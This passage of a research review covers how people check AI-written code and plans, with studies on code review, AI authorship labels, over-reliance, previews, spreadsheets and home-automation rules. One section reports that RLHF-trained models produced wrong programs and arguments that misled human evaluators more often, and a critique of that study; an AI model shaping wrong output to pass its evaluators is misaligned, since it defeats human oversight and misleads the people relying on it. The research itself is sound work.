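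In practice, reviewers often comment on something other than the program's behaviour. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Beller and colleagues of the changes developers make in response to code review. Most of the changes concerned matters such as structure and documentation, and only 15% altered what the program did. That figure doesn't measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, and clearer code may prevent later mistakes. But a long list of review comments is weak evidence that anyone has checked whether the program does what its user wanted.

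### Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

Early studies of AI coding assistants were mostly about people writing code with them. In a 2023 study, Perry and colleagues found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident in its security. Those assistants were much weaker than current ones, and writing code with an assistant is a different task from reviewing a finished change.

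A label saying that an AI wrote the code might change reviewers' judgement if they trust AI too much or too little. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments on this. In 2020, before modern language models, Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. In 2024, Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that a language model had written the code they were checking. Those students put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

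A larger experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of which were wrong. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did. Developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. This is worrying for AI-written code if the changes are large, though complex code written by a person would presumably cause the same problem.

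In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed 447 Microsoft engineers four pieces of code, three with planted bugs, and varied whether the author had supposedly used AI. The AI label again had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. The engineers did rate identical code higher when it supposedly came from a senior colleague.

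This null result is fairly strong evidence about attitudes. The experiment was large enough to detect the penalty that an earlier study had found at a Chinese technology company, where far fewer engineers used AI. Nearly 98% of the Microsoft participants themselves used AI to write code, so the result may not apply to reviewers who are less used to AI. Some participants may also have missed the label, which was in a short message accompanying the code.

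The study by Butler and colleagues is weaker evidence about bug detection because they analysed ratings and comment counts, not the number of bugs found. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

Khojah and colleagues used eye tracking to test whether people read code differently when it is labelled as the work of a language model. The 32 practitioners in the study reviewed code written by humans, some of which carried this label. They spent up to 60% more time looking at a passage when it was labelled, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not record how many people found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

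The labels in this experiment also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it. Some treated it as a requirement to check the code against, which reviewers lack when they see only the code. But a prompt records only part of what someone intended. One prompt specified a temperature conversion "for interval celsius to kelvin", and a reader has to know that a difference of ten degrees Celsius is also a difference of ten kelvins, so the conversion should not add 273.15.

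Developers say they treat AI-written changes more strictly. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a human-written one. These answers don't necessarily conflict with the experiments, since the survey covered whole working situations, including who would take responsibility for the code, while the experiments changed only a label. The answers also show only what people believe they do.

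Labels on AI-written code may become less effective as such code becomes normal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about codebases where nearly every change has a label. It still recommends labels, because Tang and colleagues' participants could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help.

None of this gives a reliable estimate of how often people catch mistakes when they review complete changes by current AI systems. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and over-reliance on AI as work still to be done. The closest figure probably comes from Kaufman and colleagues' study, in which programmers rejected 49% of incorrect AI-written postconditions, but those postconditions came from older models and accompanied very short functions.

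### When there is too much to review

AI also changes how much code people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. By the end of the study, about 90% of changes were labeled as written by AI.

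| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer | 1× | 2× |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Among changes that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. A careful reviewer may have nothing to add, so approval without comment doesn't prove that a review was careless. But the median reviewer completed about as many reviews with comments each month as before, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have approved most of the extra work without comment.

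AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion, after adjustment for size and author. This time includes waiting, so it is not evidence that reviewers read more carefully. The typical AI-written change altered 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. At the recommended limit of 100 lines an hour, reviewing 66 lines would take about 40 minutes, which is a long time for a reviewer whose workload has just doubled.

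Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier work declined slightly, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that accepted changes written by AI agents were less often the source of a later bug than accepted changes written by people, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of the periods examined.

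The company data suggest that less human review doesn't necessarily lead quickly to many more visible bugs. This may be because the AI-written code was good enough to need less review, because AI reviewers caught what people would have found, or because developers gave AI the safer tasks.

Reverts and bug reports are much less informative about intent mismatches than about code that fails. If a feature works reliably but does something slightly different from what a customer wanted, nobody may undo it or report a bug. The correction may arrive months later as a request for a new feature. A study by He and colleagues compared how often developers followed up AI-written changes with bug fixes and how often with new features. It treated bug fixes as the sign of trouble, so it would have counted this kind of correction as harmless.

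## Why do people approve plans that are wrong?

In the first capture-the-flag experiment, people usually misjudged specifications that allowed a loss, even though they were paid for correct answers. Researchers have proposed several explanations for mistakes like these. More than one may apply to the same person, but these explanations suggest different remedies.

### Looking for a case that works

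In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them they followed a rule. To find the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers and learned each time whether the set followed it. Many suspected that the numbers had to go up by two, so they tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, got a "yes", and announced their guess. The rule was only that each number be larger than the one before. Six students found it without announcing a wrong rule first.

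Psychologists call this positive testing: trying a case that should work if one's guess is right. The students needed a case that should fail, such as 1, 2, 10. Someone validating a plan can make the same mistake. Suppose a person wants a program to accept only numbers that go up by two, and an AI writes

```python
def accepts(a, b, c):
    return a < b < c
```

The person tries 8, 10, 12, and the program accepts it, as it will accept every other set the person wants. Only an unwanted set, such as 1, 2, 10, can show that the program accepts too much. If the program were too strict instead, and accepted only even numbers, trying 3, 5, 7 would expose the fault. In the notation for soundness and completeness, trying wanted cases can reveal behaviour that the plan wrongly rules out ($I \setminus S$) but never behaviour that it wrongly allows ($S \setminus I$).

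The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that positive testing is often the best way to discover that a guess is wrong, particularly when what one is looking for is rare.

People can also look for failures when the task encourages it. In a common version of a puzzle Wason devised in 1966, four cards show 3, 8, blue and red, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The answer is the 8 and the red card, but most people leave out the red card, even though an even number on its back would break the rule. They do much better when the rule is a social one, such as a minimum drinking age, and their job is to catch people breaking it.

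In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that students who judged AI-written programs wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. But the students also looked for failures by searching the code for places where it might crash on unusual inputs.

Positive testing doesn't explain some other errors well. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study often accepted postconditions that would have failed when run, and they may not have tried any inputs.

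### Checking costs effort

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A person who satisfices stops reading a plan once it seems acceptable.

A related account treats checking as an investment. Let $p$ be the chance that a plan is wrong, $q$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the loss from approving a wrong plan, and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

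$$p\,q\,L > c.$$

If one plan in ten is wrong, a check catches half of all errors, and an unnoticed error wastes an hour, then the check saves three minutes on average. A reviewer who skips a ten-minute check in this situation has made a reasonable choice, even though they will approve some wrong plans.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this account in five studies with 731 people. Participants looked for which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, usually a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

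| Comparison | Participants | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or none, small and medium mazes | 170 | No detectable difference |
| Highlighted path or none, large mazes | 170 | Fewer with the path |
| Highlighted path or written directions, medium and large mazes | 340 | Fewer with the highlighted path |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze | 114 | Fewer with the larger bonus |

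Written directions ("left, up, right…") helped no more than giving no explanation, presumably because following them was about as much work as solving the maze. In an exploratory study, the path changed colour where it broke through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People can therefore reject wrong answers when the error is obvious enough. They also check more when they have more to gain.

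The medium maze results fit this account less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to help people catch errors there, but it did not detectably help, and they suggested afterwards that the maze might not have been hard enough. Yet in another of their studies, people valued the path more in medium mazes than in small ones, giving up more of their potential reward to see it.

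Errors are also harder to see in a plan that misreads a request than in a maze, where anyone can see that a line crosses a wall. The capture-the-flag players earned more per correct answer than the maze players with the larger bonus, but they still did badly. Higher stakes raise $L$, but if people don't know how to find the error, $q$ is close to zero and more effort gains them little. This would also explain why drawing routes doubled the time people spent without clearly improving their judgements.

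### Trusting a system that is usually right

People may also form a general opinion of a system and apply it to every suggestion instead of judging each one on its merits. Someone who approves an agent's actions many times a day could easily develop this habit.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to encourage people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and 75% of the time it was right about which ingredient to remove. In the plain versions, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with a statement of its confidence. Three other versions were designed to make people think first. In one, they gave their own answer before seeing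 the AI's and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient to remove as follows:

| Choice | No AI | Plain versions | Think-first versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | 51% | 27% | 26% |

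About half the people without an AI got these questions right, so the errors were not especially hard to avoid. The AI's suggestion misled people, and thinking first prevented some of the errors.

Over all questions, however, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time with the plain versions and 57% with the think-first versions. These averages imply that people rejected correct suggestions slightly more often when they had to think first, about 33% of the time compared with 28%. The detection rate rose more, from 36% to 52%, so $d'$ went from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Thinking first therefore improved people's judgement slightly and also made them somewhat more suspicious of the suggestions.

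Relying on the AI was reasonable here. People without it chose the right ingredient 42% of the time, while accepting every suggestion would have scored 75%, well above either group with AI help. Over-reliance is a problem mainly when errors have serious consequences or when the person is supposed to catch them.

There is mixed evidence that the think-first versions were also less popular. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, but average ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly between the plain and think-first versions. People who said they enjoy mental effort benefited most from the think-first versions, yet rated them significantly lower for both trust and preference. An aid that improves judgement could therefore fail because the people it helps switch it off.

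The AI's accuracy never varied, so the experiment doesn't show that people followed it because it was usually right. They may have stuck with the first answer they saw, or followed the AI to save effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues prefer the effort explanation and suggest that a forced delay works by making blind reliance less convenient. The three think-first versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment also doesn't identify answering first as the useful step.

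### Wrong output can become more convincing

The system's output can also lead people to approve wrong plans. Developers often train language models on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours outputs that the second model scores highly. If people approve some wrong outputs, this method can reward whatever made those outputs convincing.

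Wen and colleagues compared models before and after such training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated false approvals only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

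| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, but evaluators' overall error rate rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, depending on the setting. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the increase.

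In the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the students' testing habits. After training, some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests but all of the student's, while the earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the student's first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so the students depended more on their tests.

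A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the training. They found that the training code cut the texts in the reading task so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

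Chandna and colleagues repaired these faults for the reading task with general ratings, switched to a newer model, and let it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it had not improved in the original setup. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, most of that gain disappeared. They report that Wen's team considers limited information realistic for human evaluation, since people in a hurry can't read everything either.

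Chandna and colleagues found that the code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The rise in false approvals therefore still shows that equally wrong outputs can differ greatly in how often they mislead people. It is much less certain that ordinary training on approval produces the more misleading outputs.

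A system's errors can also become harder to notice even if it is not trained on approval. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the 80 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. They catch 74 and miss 26. If a better AI avoids 70 of the easy errors, 30 errors remain, of which reviewers catch 11 and miss 19. The detection rate falls from 74% to 37%, even though fewer errors are missed. A lower detection rate for a newer system therefore does not prove that its users are worse off.

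### Finding out what one wants

All of these explanations assume that the person knows what they want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that this assumption can fail. Nine people who build products with language models tried a tool that creates automatic checks on a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked some outputs good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that agreed best with their marks.

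Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they went along, which the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

Another criterion was that outputs should contain no hashtags. One participant took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which only tested for the "#" character. This suited the second participant but not the first, who had worked out what they wanted only after grading several outputs. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

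A mismatch is harder to define when the user's intent changes. Suppose a user approves a check that requires every item to be a proper noun, and later rejects it as too strict. The check hasn't changed, but it matched what the user wanted at first and no longer does. Whether the first approval was a mistake depends on which version of the user's intent counts. Measuring how often people detect mismatches therefore requires a fixed standard. The capture-the-flag experiments had one because participants were told what winning meant.

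Judging a plan by the user's final view draws on the most information, but people can lower their expectations to suit what the system produces. The plan then helps set the standard by which they judge it. An experiment could test for this by showing people the same outputs in different orders. If their final criteria depended on what they saw first, the final view would be a poor standard too.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that people's criteria may never fully settle, because people keep having new questions as they see new outputs. Their evidence is suggestive but limited, since participants had at most 40 minutes and mostly worked on a task the researchers had chosen, and the study did not measure whether the revised criteria were better. Changing intent also can't explain errors in experiments where the goal was clear and fixed. It probably matters most for requests that leave a lot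 open, such as the programming task that did not say what to do with an empty word.

### Which aids should work

Each explanation predicts that some aids will help more than others.

| Why people approve wrong plans | What should help | What should help less |
|---|---|---|
| They try cases they expect to work | Cases chosen to make the plan fail | A preview on cases the user picks |
| Checking costs too much effort | A display that makes errors obvious, or higher stakes | A long written explanation |
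| They trust the system in general | Stating the expected result before seeing the plan's | An explanation shown with the answer |
| The output is convincing | Tests that the system was not trained to pass | More time, or more simple tests |
| They are still deciding what they want | Early examples of undecided cases, with a chance to revise | A strict comparison with the first request |

Some of these predictions conflict. A preview that lets users try their own inputs makes checking easier, so it should help if effort is the main obstacle. But if positive testing is the main obstacle, users will mostly try cases they want the plan to allow, and they will still approve plans that allow too much. A study that used only overly strict plans could not distinguish these explanations, because the cases users want allowed would expose the faults either way.

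Asking people to state the expected result first has a similar difficulty. It should keep a wrong plan from swaying them, but it also makes them commit before they have seen the cases that might change their mind. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Someone who commits to an expected result too early might reject a good plan for the same reason.

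## Does showing what a plan would do help people find mistakes?

A preview runs a formal plan on particular data, or in a particular situation, and displays the result so that the person can compare it with what they expected. Suppose a biologist asks an AI for a function that finds the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a DNA sequence, taking the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. The AI writes

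```python
def most_common_pair(dna):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(dna) - 1):
        pair = dna[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

For "tatagag", this function returns "ta", but the answer should have been "ag". The two pairs tie, and the function returns the one that appeared first in the sequence. The answer "ta" looks reasonable, and the biologist would have to count pairs by hand to see that it is wrong. The tie is easy to see if the preview also shows the value of `counts` just before the last line, {ta: 2, at: 1, ag: 2, ga: 1}.

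The preview helps here only because the sequence contains a tie. On a sequence with a clear winner, the function gives the right answer and every intermediate value looks correct.

### Spreadsheets that record what someone has checked

An ordinary spreadsheet displays the result of each formula as soon as someone enters it, but the spreadsheet builders in Panko's research still badly underestimated their errors. In the late 1990s, Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and colleagues began making spreadsheets record which results a person had checked. They called the method "What You See Is What You Test".

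Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, explain the WYSIWYT method with a spreadsheet for ordering office supplies. One cell, BudgetOK?, reports whether an order is within budget. At first, every cell with a formula has a red border, which means "untested". If the user decides that BudgetOK? is right for the current order, they click a box in its corner and a checkmark appears. The border then turns partly blue, because the formula has two branches and the current order used only one. To turn it fully blue, the user must enter an order that uses the other branch and check that answer too. Cells that supplied values for the approved result also become bluer. If the user later changes a formula, the affected borders lose some of their blue.

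The colours follow a rule about links between cells. Each link joins a place where a cell gets its value to a place where a formula uses that value. Testing is complete when, for every link, the user has approved at least one result that depended on it.

According to Fisher and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that the method helped people test spreadsheets more thoroughly and efficiently, and find faults in them. A survey, *End User Software Engineering*, reports that people who saw computed values without this kind of feedback were significantly more overconfident. A preview alone can therefore reassure people without making them check more.

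The borders record the user's approval, which can be mistaken. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005) asked 20 students with no programming experience to test and correct two spreadsheets, each with five faults. The students could put a checkmark on a value they thought was right or an X-mark on one they thought was wrong.

| Spreadsheet | Checkmarks on wrong values | X-marks on correct values |
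|---|---|---|
| Grades | 9.0% of checkmarks | 6.0% of X-marks |
| Payroll (harder) | 20.6% of checkmarks | 3.3% of X-marks |

Detection rates also depend on how many marks of each kind people made, so these percentages don't measure them. On the payroll spreadsheet, participants would have recognised 82% of the wrong values they judged if they had used equal numbers of checkmarks and X-marks, but 48% if they had used five checkmarks for every X-mark. Participants also chose which cells to mark, so they may have skipped the ones they were unsure about.

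A mistaken checkmark does further damage by making the borders of the faulty cell and the cells that feed into it bluer. The software also uses the marks to help locate faults. An X-mark shades the cells that contributed to the wrong value, with darker shades for more likely causes, and checkmarks lighten the shading. In two of the three versions that Ruthruff and colleagues describe, it takes two checkmarks to cancel one X-mark. This makes sense if X-marks are more reliable than checkmarks, as they were in this study.

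Users who run out of ideas can press a "Help Me Test" button to search for input values that exercise untested parts of the spreadsheet. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* (2004), a list of the project's experiments, describes a study in which 12 people thought aloud while modifying a spreadsheet. The six with the button did much better. They tried their own values first and used the button when the task became difficult. The group was tiny, but the result suggests people will accept help choosing test cases.

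Even full coverage cannot reveal an omission, such as a missing insurance row in a household budget, because the borders track only links between existing formulas.

### Watching a program's values

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether continuously displaying values would help people judge AI-written Python. The study had 17 participants, 15 of them students. Eight used an editor that showed the values of variables beside the code and updated them after every edit. The other nine had to click a button to run the code and had to add print statements to see intermediate values.

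Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and for each task they received five AI suggestions that they could try out and edit. The first task was the DNA problem above, and none of the suggestions was right. The second was to use pandas, a Python library for tabular data, to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, and two of the suggestions were right.

| Outcome | Live values (8 people) | No live values (9 people) |
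|---|---|---|
| DNA task: submitted a wrong program without noticing | 0 | 3 |
| Dog task: ran out of time while still judging the suggestions | 0 | 3 |

All six failures occurred in the group without live values, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that live values help.

Ferdowsi and colleagues call the first kind of failure over-reliance on the AI and the second under-reliance. The second label is debatable, because the three people who ran out of time were trying to use the suggestions but struggled to see and compare the outputs. One said, "I forgot which ones looked decent." The study therefore shows little about whether live values make people less likely to reject correct programs out of distrust.

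Five of the eight people with live values noticed the tie in the intermediate counts, compared with only one person without live values. Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code, and the other two tested only one suggestion. One of these two had also relied on a comment that incorrectly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically.

Live values also made the dog task easier. Participants who had them spent a median of 14% of their time in the suggestion panel, compared with 30% for those who didn't, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. They reported no lower workload on the DNA task. Some participants explained that the dog program only had to work on the table in front of them, whereas the DNA function had to work on any sequence. Seeing the right output is nearly enough to check a program when the preview includes all the data the program has to handle.

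These results fit the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. But they depend on the researchers having supplied a DNA sequence with a tie in it. The suggestions also came from models that are now several years old, and a current model would be much less likely to ignore a rule stated in the request. Its remaining mistakes are more likely to involve cases the request doesn't mention, and the user may not have an example that reveals them.

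### What people look at in practice

Many people who use AI for programming do run the result. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified accounts of how researchers check AI-written scientific code:

| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Run the code and see whether it produces errors | 53% |
| Inspect the output | 23% |
| Read the code | 19% |
| Look at a plot | 16% |
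| Compare with a known result | 8% |
| Run a test suite | 3% |

These figures may understate how often people look at output, because some accounts mentioned several checks and the first category includes vague answers such as "I tested it". Still, running without errors is poor evidence that code does what the user meant. For example, the DNA function above never crashes on a tie, whether or not it handles the tie as the user intended.

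People may need to check more than the output to find mistakes. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes a study in which data analysts checked AI-written analyses with a purpose-built tool. They examined both the procedure and the data, and often made quick sanity checks on the data. To verify how the AI had grouped the data, they also needed to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts.

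An analyst who looks at only a program's steps or only its data could easily miss a mistake. For example, one shop makes a single sale of £100, and another makes nine sales of £10 each. An analyst asks an AI for the average sale, which is £19, but the AI's program averages each shop's sales and then averages the two results, giving £55. A check for impossible values wouldn't catch this, because £55 is still between the smallest and largest sale. The steps show that the program gave each shop equal weight, and the data show that one shop had nine times as many sales as the other.

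ColDeco, a spreadsheet tool developed by Ferdowsi and others, shows people who don't read code both a formula's intermediate results and an explanation of each step. *Co-audit* (2023) gives the example of an AI-written formula that should combine the initials of a person's first, middle and last names. The user can split the formula into helper columns, such as one that joins the first two initials, each with a description in ordinary language. If the final abbreviation is wrong for someone with no middle name, the user can look along the row for the column where it first goes wrong. ColDeco also summarises the rows to point out those that may need closer inspection.

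Another approach shows how an edit to the code changes the data. *Diff in the Loop* (Wang, Epperson and colleagues, 2022) tried this with 16 professional data scientists and found that it helped them understand the implications of their work. That is useful, but it doesn't measure how often people find mistakes, because someone can understand exactly how a table changed and still approve a change they should have rejected.

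### Home-automation rules

The behaviour of home-automation rules depends on what happens in the house and in what order, so there is no table of data to preview. People often predict this behaviour wrongly. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten types of bug, arising from control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people online prewritten rules, half of them with bugs. For most types, people found it harder to predict what a rule would do when the rule contained the bug.

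A common source of trouble is the difference between an event, which happens at an instant ("Alice falls asleep"), and a state, which lasts ("Alice is asleep"). Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, argued that earlier work had neglected this distinction, and Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, report that non-programmers often confuse the two. For example, Alice might read the rule "IF Alice falls asleep THEN lock the front door" as "keep the door locked while I'm asleep".

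| Time | What happens | What the rule does | Door afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:30 | Alice falls asleep | Locks the door | Locked |
| 23:15 | Bob comes home and unlocks the door | Nothing, because Alice is already asleep | Unlocked |
| 07:00 | Alice wakes up | Nothing | Unlocked |

To get what she wanted, Alice could add "IF the front door unlocks WHILE Alice is asleep THEN lock the front door". But in some systems, such a rule stops the door from unlocking at all, so Bob could not get in. A preview of Bob's return would show Alice both the gap in the first rule and what closing it involves. She may then decide she wants something else.

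*Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents displays for comparing two or more sets of rules. In one example, programs A and B both lock the door when Alice falls asleep and when night begins. Program A also keeps the door locked while Alice is asleep *and* it is night, whereas Program B keeps it locked while she is asleep *or* it is night. The programs therefore differ when Alice naps during the day and when she is awake at night. In both situations, A lets someone unlock the door and B does not.

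The researchers tested five displays:

| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Rule list | The rules of one program at a time |
| Text comparison | Two rule lists side by side, with differences highlighted |
| Flowcharts | Each situation in which two programs have different outcomes |
| Questions | The same kind of situations, with a choice of outcomes, then a score for each program |
| Properties | Statements about what is always or never true under each program |

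To produce the last three, the software treats the house as a set of states. With Alice asleep or awake, day or night, and the door locked or unlocked, there are $2^3 = 8$ states. Events move the house from one state to another, and rules can change where it ends up. For flowcharts and questions, the software finds the states the house can reach under every program being compared, tries each event in each of those states, and reports where the outcomes differ. For properties, it looks for states the house can never reach. If the house can never be in a state with Alice asleep and the door unlocked, the software reports that the door will always be locked when Alice is asleep.

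Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 107 people to one of the displays and gave each person six tasks. In each task, people read a goal and had to identify which programs met it. The table lists the displays that led significantly more people to the right answer than a rule list or a text comparison did.

| Task | Better than the rule list | Better than the text comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Check a small addition to a short program | None | None |
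| Choose a correction to a short program | None | None |
| Check a security-camera program with redundant rules | Flowcharts, questions, properties | Flowcharts, questions |
| Keep exactly one of three windows open | Flowcharts, questions | Flowcharts |
| Choose among 27 programs | None | None |
| Allow only one device to be on at a time | Questions, properties | Questions, properties |

For short programs, reading the rules worked about as well as anything else. The new displays helped most with long programs in which many rules affected the same devices. Flowcharts were useful when there were few differences to look through, and properties were useful for general goals, such as saving electricity by never having two devices on at once. For the 27 programs, questions worked better than flowcharts, which show only one of the 351 possible pairs of programs at a time.

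Across all six tasks, people who had flowcharts or questions gave more correct answers than people with any of the other three displays, without taking significantly longer. Participants overall still averaged only 2.9 correct answers out of 6. Confidence did not differ significantly between displays, so people with the better displays did not seem to know they were doing better.

A preview can mislead people by leaving something out. In the first task, the properties display had nothing to show because neither program guaranteed any property of the kind it checked for. Some participants thought the display was broken, and a few concluded that the two programs were the same. People with this display did significantly worse on the task than people with the plain rule list.

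The experiment is good evidence that displays of behaviour can help people choose between complicated programs. It is weaker evidence that they help people notice, unprompted, that a program doesn't do what they meant, because participants had a written goal and knew they were looking for differences. Zhao and colleagues also designed the tasks to bring out the strengths of particular displays, so the overall scores depend on the mix of tasks.

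A comparison also hides any mistake that the programs share. If two programs both lock Bob out while Alice is asleep, the flowcharts leave out that situation because the outcomes are the same. Simulating a single program avoids this problem, though someone still has to think of simulating Bob's return. In *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019) built a tool that highlights possible problems in a set of rules and lets users step through what the rules do. In an exploratory study with 15 people, the tool helped them identify and understand such problems.

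### The row that nobody sees

Choosing what to preview is harder still with large tables. Suppose a shop has a table of 10,000 sales and its owner asks an AI for total revenue after discounts. The AI writes

```python
sales["net"] = sales["price"] * (1 - sales["discount"])
total = sales["net"].sum()
```

The preview shows the first 20 rows. Each has a discount entered, even if it is zero, and the correct net price, so the owner approves the program. In row 5,000, a cashier left the discount empty for a £400 sale at full price. In pandas, a calculation with an empty value normally gives an empty result, and `sum` skips empty results by default. The total therefore leaves out the sale without an error message.

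Picking 20 rows at random would not help much if empty discounts are rare. If a share $b$ of the rows have an empty discount, the chance that the preview includes at least one such row is about $1 - (1 - b)^{20}$.

| Rows with an empty discount | Chance that 20 random rows include one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% |

If one row in 100 has an empty discount, a preview of randomly chosen rows would need about 300 of them for a 95% chance of including one, and the owner would still have to notice it. Showing the first 20 rows can be even less representative. If the table is in date order and cashiers only began leaving discounts empty in June, the preview will show only rows from January, none of which has an empty discount.

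Running the program on all 10,000 rows does not solve the problem, because the owner sees only a total. Unless they already know roughly what the total should be, they would not notice if it were £400 too low. Coloured borders wouldn't help either. The formula for the net price has no branches, so a single checkmark on an ordinary row would turn its border fully blue.

The home-automation displays avoid this difficulty because the software can examine every state. Even the largest task in Zhao and colleagues' study had only seven yes-or-no facts, which gives 128 states. A table of sales can contain far more combinations of values, so a preview can show only some of them. The preview would be more useful if it put unusual rows first, such as those with empty values, or showed how many rows had no net price.

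Even when row 5,000 is on the screen, the owner has to decide what its empty discount means. It might mean that the customer paid full price, or that the cashier forgot to record a discount. If the customer paid full price, the program should count the whole £400. If the cashier forgot, the right amount is unknown, and the owner may want the program to flag the sale and leave it out of the total.

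## How can a system choose examples that expose a misunderstanding?

One way to find row 5,000 in the sales table is to write the program twice. Suppose the AI also produces a version that treats an empty discount as zero:

```python
net_a = sales["price"] * (1 - sales["discount"])
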